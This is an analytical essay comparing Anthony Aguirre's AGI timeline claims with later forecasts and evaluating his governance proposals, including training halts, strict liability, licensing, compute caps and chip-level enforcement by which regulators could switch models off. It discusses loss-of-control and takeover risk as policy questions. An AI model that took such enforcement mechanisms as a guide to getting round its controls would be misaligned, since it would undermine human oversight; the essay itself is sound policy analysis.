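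A March 2025 panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence included a survey of 475 researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging whether those methods would work rather than when AGI would arrive, though skeptics often cite the figure against short timelines. Aguirre could have agreed with them, since he expected most of the missing abilities to need other techniques in addition to scaling.

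The Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in 2025. Its *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts expect AI to have major effects by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. This range is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's description of a field that disagreed only about "how many months or years".

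Even the panel's short-term forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. Its members predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Todd reports that AI had already reached three hours in April. As a member of the panel, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts. By September the best score was 94%.

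### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published by a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project a month after Aguirre's essay, became the best-known forecast of early AGI. It describes in detail how companies might automate AI research and then build superintelligence. The title refers to the year its authors considered most likely for this, though their median estimates were later. Many readers mistook it for a prediction that this would happen in 2027.

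When a forecast has a long tail, its median can fall well after its most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances for many years after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is only 45%, so the median is 2030 or later. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031.

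By January 2026, both medians had moved later, Kokotajlo's to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat from 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the newspapers had compared the year previously considered most likely with the new medians, and that some had mistaken Lifland's settings on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo had moved his median by more than two years, but the press made the change look larger.

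In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction and moved the two medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the project expected. Four months later, the project estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario.

The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. Such AI is very close to Aguirre's full AGI, so this forecast is more directly relevant to his claim than the Metaculus questions are.

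It also depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI assistance is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. This surprise may mean that the measurement is too high as well as that the old model was too slow. Their simpler extrapolations mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

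FutureSearch found the same reversal among the people it tracks. Most moved their timelines later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them sooner. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that he recorded a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but that opinion shifted again before he published it.

### The forecasts compared

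Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that organizations are slow to adopt new technology and cautious about using it where mistakes have serious consequences.

| Source | Event | Forecast | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | "AGI (by some definition)" | 25% by March 2026 to March 2027; 50% by March 2027 to March 2030 | None from Aguirre; Metaculus now gives full AGI 25% by March 2028 and 50% by November 2030 |
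| *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 50% by 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2031 (Lifland) | November 2026: 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| 80,000 Hours | AGI, by several definitions | Before 2030 is "a realistic possibility"; no probability | Newer Metaculus figures added in February 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI better than humans at every task | 25% by the early 2030s; 50% by 2047 | December 2024 survey: famous open math problem solved by about 2054 |
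| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, March 2025 | AGI from scaling current methods | No date; 76% think it unlikely | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 50% by 2030 (experts) or 2028 (superforecasters) | June 2026 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy | Decades; no probability | None |

80,000 Hours concluded from its review that expert opinion can't rule out AGI before 2030 or show that it will arrive by then. This describes the evidence more accurately than Aguirre does, and it would still have supported his demand for early action, since a government doesn't need a consensus to prepare for a serious possibility.

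Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if capabilities keep improving quickly. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. But slow adoption is easier to imagine for today's AI, which still needs supervision, than for Aguirre's full AGI, which would not need it.

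## How the expected date shaped the policy proposals

Aguirre expected AGI to arrive too soon for governments to rely on ordinary lawmaking alone. He wrote that large-scale regulation opposed by industry takes political conviction and time, and that at the current pace of AI it "may take more time than we have available". He therefore proposed quick, crude measures as stopgaps while governments worked on slower, more thorough ones.

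Aguirre's example of slow lawmaking is the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. At that pace, a law proposed in March 2025, when the essay appeared, would take effect around September 2028. That is in the middle of the essay's 2027 to 2030 range for even odds of AGI, so by his figures AGI could easily come first.

| Measure | Who would act | When |
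|---|---|---|
| Halt to the largest training runs | US executive branch, by request | At once |
| Stricter liability for the most dangerous AI | Legislatures | "Immediately", without waiting for detailed standards |
| Registration of large training runs, and controls on AI chips | US president or an existing agency | Within about a year |
| Licensing | Probably a new regulator | No date |
| International agency with power to set limits | The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips | No date |

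The first step needs no new law. The US government would cite national security and ask every company that is based in the US, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any new training run that might exceed a set amount of compute. In the 2023 version, Aguirre wanted this pause to be indefinite and expected most companies to comply, "even if they complain". In 2025 he added that the US should press other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused. This warning makes the request easier to defend in Washington, but one uncooperative country could then end the pause.

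Aguirre wants developers to face strict liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable, so that they would pay for any harm it caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could avoid the stricter rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Liability would be quick to introduce only in the sense that legislators would not have to invent a technical standard first, since courts already handle explosives and other hazardous materials in a similar way. Legislators would still have to pass a law, and someone would have to define "weak" and "passive".

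Aguirre hopes this threat would persuade companies not to build full AGI until they could control it. He concedes that lawsuits take years and that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm. A company that expected AGI to make it enormously powerful might accept the risk, and a catastrophe could destroy the courts needed to compensate victims. He therefore wants judges to be able to order a halt before any harm occurs, and licensing to take over later. Under licensing, a developer would need a regulator's approval before training AI that was strong in all three respects, and would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm before releasing it.

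### Why Aguirre chose compute

Licensing requires judging what an AI can do, which is difficult and open to dispute. A limit on compute is simpler. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, officials can count it, and the necessary chips are expensive and come from very few companies. ASML makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of the chips. A government could therefore check compliance through a handful of companies instead of monitoring every programmer.

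Chips can also help enforce the limit. Aguirre (2025) explains in *How to not build AGI* that a chip can contain a secret key that lets it prove its identity and run only with permission. A regulator could license a small amount of computation at a time and switch a model off by declining to renew the license. The regulator could also limit how many chips work together by restricting which others each chip may connect to. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the features needed for a first version, which is an important advantage if AGI is only a few years away. More secure versions would need new generations of chips.

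The essay proposes capping the total computation that any AI output can depend on at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed of any AI system at 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre roughly equates the speed cap to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the common AI chip of the time, working as one system. A system running at that speed would reach the cap on total computation in about four months.

The compute caps are mainly meant to stop superintelligence. Aguirre calls compute limits a blunt tool and says they are unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limits are quite low. His plan relies mainly on liability and licensing to prevent full AGI.

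The 2023 paper used much lower limits. Its formal plan left the numbers blank, but its worked examples capped training at 10^25 FLOP, about what GPT-4 had needed, and running at 10^16 FLOP per second. The 2025 caps are 100 times and 10,000 times higher, respectively. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre had described AI beyond the earlier limit as profoundly risky, though he admitted not knowing how far developers could go before losing control. He set both limits close to the largest systems of the time and did not calculate either from where control would fail.

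### Whether any model has passed the cap

No model in Epoch AI's published figures has reached 10^27 FLOP. The largest known training run there is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came closer, with the New York Times putting its training at nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10^27, according to Michael Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026). That figure predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, either of which may have passed 10^27.

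None of these estimates is precise enough to establish whether a model exceeds the cap. Even the records that Epoch AI labels "Confident" can be wrong by a factor of three, which would be enough to put Grok 4 over it. Aguirre also counts more compute than is usual, including the compute used to prepare the data and, if a larger model generated training material for a smaller one, the compute used to train the larger model. GPT-6 Astra might already be illegal under his rules.

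If no model has yet been trained with more than 10^27 operations, one probably will be soon. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 online. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Lee (2025) expects a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, that site could perform 10^27 operations in about six days.

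The more awkward finding for Aguirre is that the training cap would have done little so far. If the usual estimates are right, a cap in force since March 2025 would not have blocked any known training run up to and including GPT-6 Astra's, although AI improved enormously in that time. Training compute can even fall from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes that drop to OpenAI's focus on improving the model after its initial training, though OpenAI probably used more compute overall once its experiments are included. Aguirre's rules would not count discarded trial models, so a company could use a lot of compute looking for better methods without approaching the cap.

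### How quickly better methods would erode the cap

As methods improve, developers need less compute to achieve the same result. Aguirre cites a study in which image recognition needed 2.5 times less compute each year for equal performance. If that rate applied to advanced AI, a fixed compute cap would allow systems after three years that would have needed about 16 times as much compute when the cap was set, and about 98 times as much after five years. Aguirre acknowledges that in this case the cap "would not be a useful one for very long".

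Keep the Future Human also cites a trend of chips getting cheaper, with the same computing performance costing about 30% less each year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of matching a given system about 580-fold in five years, so a billion-dollar training run would cost less than two million dollars. At that price, a regulator could no longer find every violator by watching a few large companies.

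Language models may be improving much faster than image recognition did. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models is falling. At its headline rate, a fixed cap would weaken as much in 13 months as it would in five years at Aguirre's rate. A reader objected that this rate was probably too high, partly because developers increasingly tailor models to the benchmarks, and the author accepted that as an important limitation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites evidence of slower progress, from research in which five well-known technical improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5. The true rate is very uncertain, but even at Aguirre's rate, a fixed cap would work only temporarily.

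Aguirre answers that the international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. If algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient each year, the agency would have to cut the cap by 60% annually. After five years it would be down to about 10^25 FLOP, a level that dozens of models had reached by mid-2025. Epoch AI expects pressure to raise compute thresholds instead, because a fixed threshold would cover a rapidly growing number of models. Aguirre's answer also relies on the slowest part of his plan, since the agency can't lower the cap until its member countries have created it, and it would then set limits through discussion with them.

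### Which proposals need a short timeline

The cap makes more sense if AGI is close. If AGI would otherwise arrive in three years, a limit that works for three years gives governments time to build something better. A fixed cap would be nearly useless against AGI that is 20 years away, because by then it would have eroded about 90-million-fold at Aguirre's rate. The emergency request to companies and the use of executive orders instead of legislation also make more sense on a short timeline. If AGI were decades away, governments would have little reason to bypass the usual process and could begin with licensing and treaties.

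Aguirre's reasons for not building AGI don't depend on when it could arrive. He argues that nobody knows how to make a superhuman system reliably do what people want, and that even if someone did, competing countries and companies would hand over more and more control to such systems. If he is right, AGI would be as dangerous in 2050 as in 2027, unless researchers solved those problems in between. A longer timeline gives them more chance to do so.

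Aguirre also argues that waiting keeps the choice open. People can build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, but they probably can't undo it once it exists, and "almost everyone" would still enjoy the benefits after a delay. He admits that slower medical progress would do real harm. The harm would grow with the delay. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would exclude roughly 7% of those alive today. That is compatible with "almost everyone", but a delay of several decades would exclude too many people. The argument therefore supports a pause of some years much better than an indefinite ban, unless the danger is as great as he believes.

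### If the date is wrong

If AGI arrived before 2028, only the request to companies, stricter liability and perhaps the first chip controls could be ready in time, and companies would receive the request when they had most to gain by ignoring it. Aguirre expects the political will for his plan to come from either intense public advocacy or a serious AI-caused disaster. With so little time, governments might have to act before any disaster had persuaded them. This is a good reason to prepare the legal authority and the chip controls early, even if they remain unused.

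If AGI takes until the 2040s, the main danger is that governments will have hurried into bad rules. For instance, if the US had made Aguirre's 2023 example of 10^25 FLOP a binding limit, it would, by his own figures, have blocked the ordinary commercial chatbots of 2025, none of which escaped human control. He could reply that his caps are adjustable, that lifting a pause is easier than reversing AGI, and that both versions allow the limit to be raised once developers can guarantee safety. He also claims that good regulation changes the direction of innovation but not the amount, which is much harder to believe of a cap designed to stop companies from building their most profitable product.

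If 2030 passes without AGI, politicians who acted on a warning of "months or years" may ignore the next one, even if it is better founded. Aguirre gave only even odds, but few voters will remember that, and he encouraged a stronger reading by calling longer timelines untenable. He would be safer resting his case on the danger and on how long governments take to prepare.

Rules triggered by events avoid part of this problem, because legislators don't have to agree on when AGI will arrive. A compute cap doesn't restrict anyone until someone wants to exceed it, and strict liability for highly autonomous, general and capable AI applies only once such AI exists. Registration is also easy to defend, because it is far less burdensome than a ban and would let governments track how quickly AI was advancing.

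As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted Aguirre's proposed halt, caps, liability regime or international agency. The closest existing measure is the EU AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks" and subjects them to extra scrutiny. Aguirre criticizes it for regulating what companies offer in Europe without stopping them from developing AGI elsewhere. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the US had rescinded it by the time he published. A law proposed in December 2026 and passed at the EU's pace would take effect around June 2030, five months before the current Metaculus median for full AGI.
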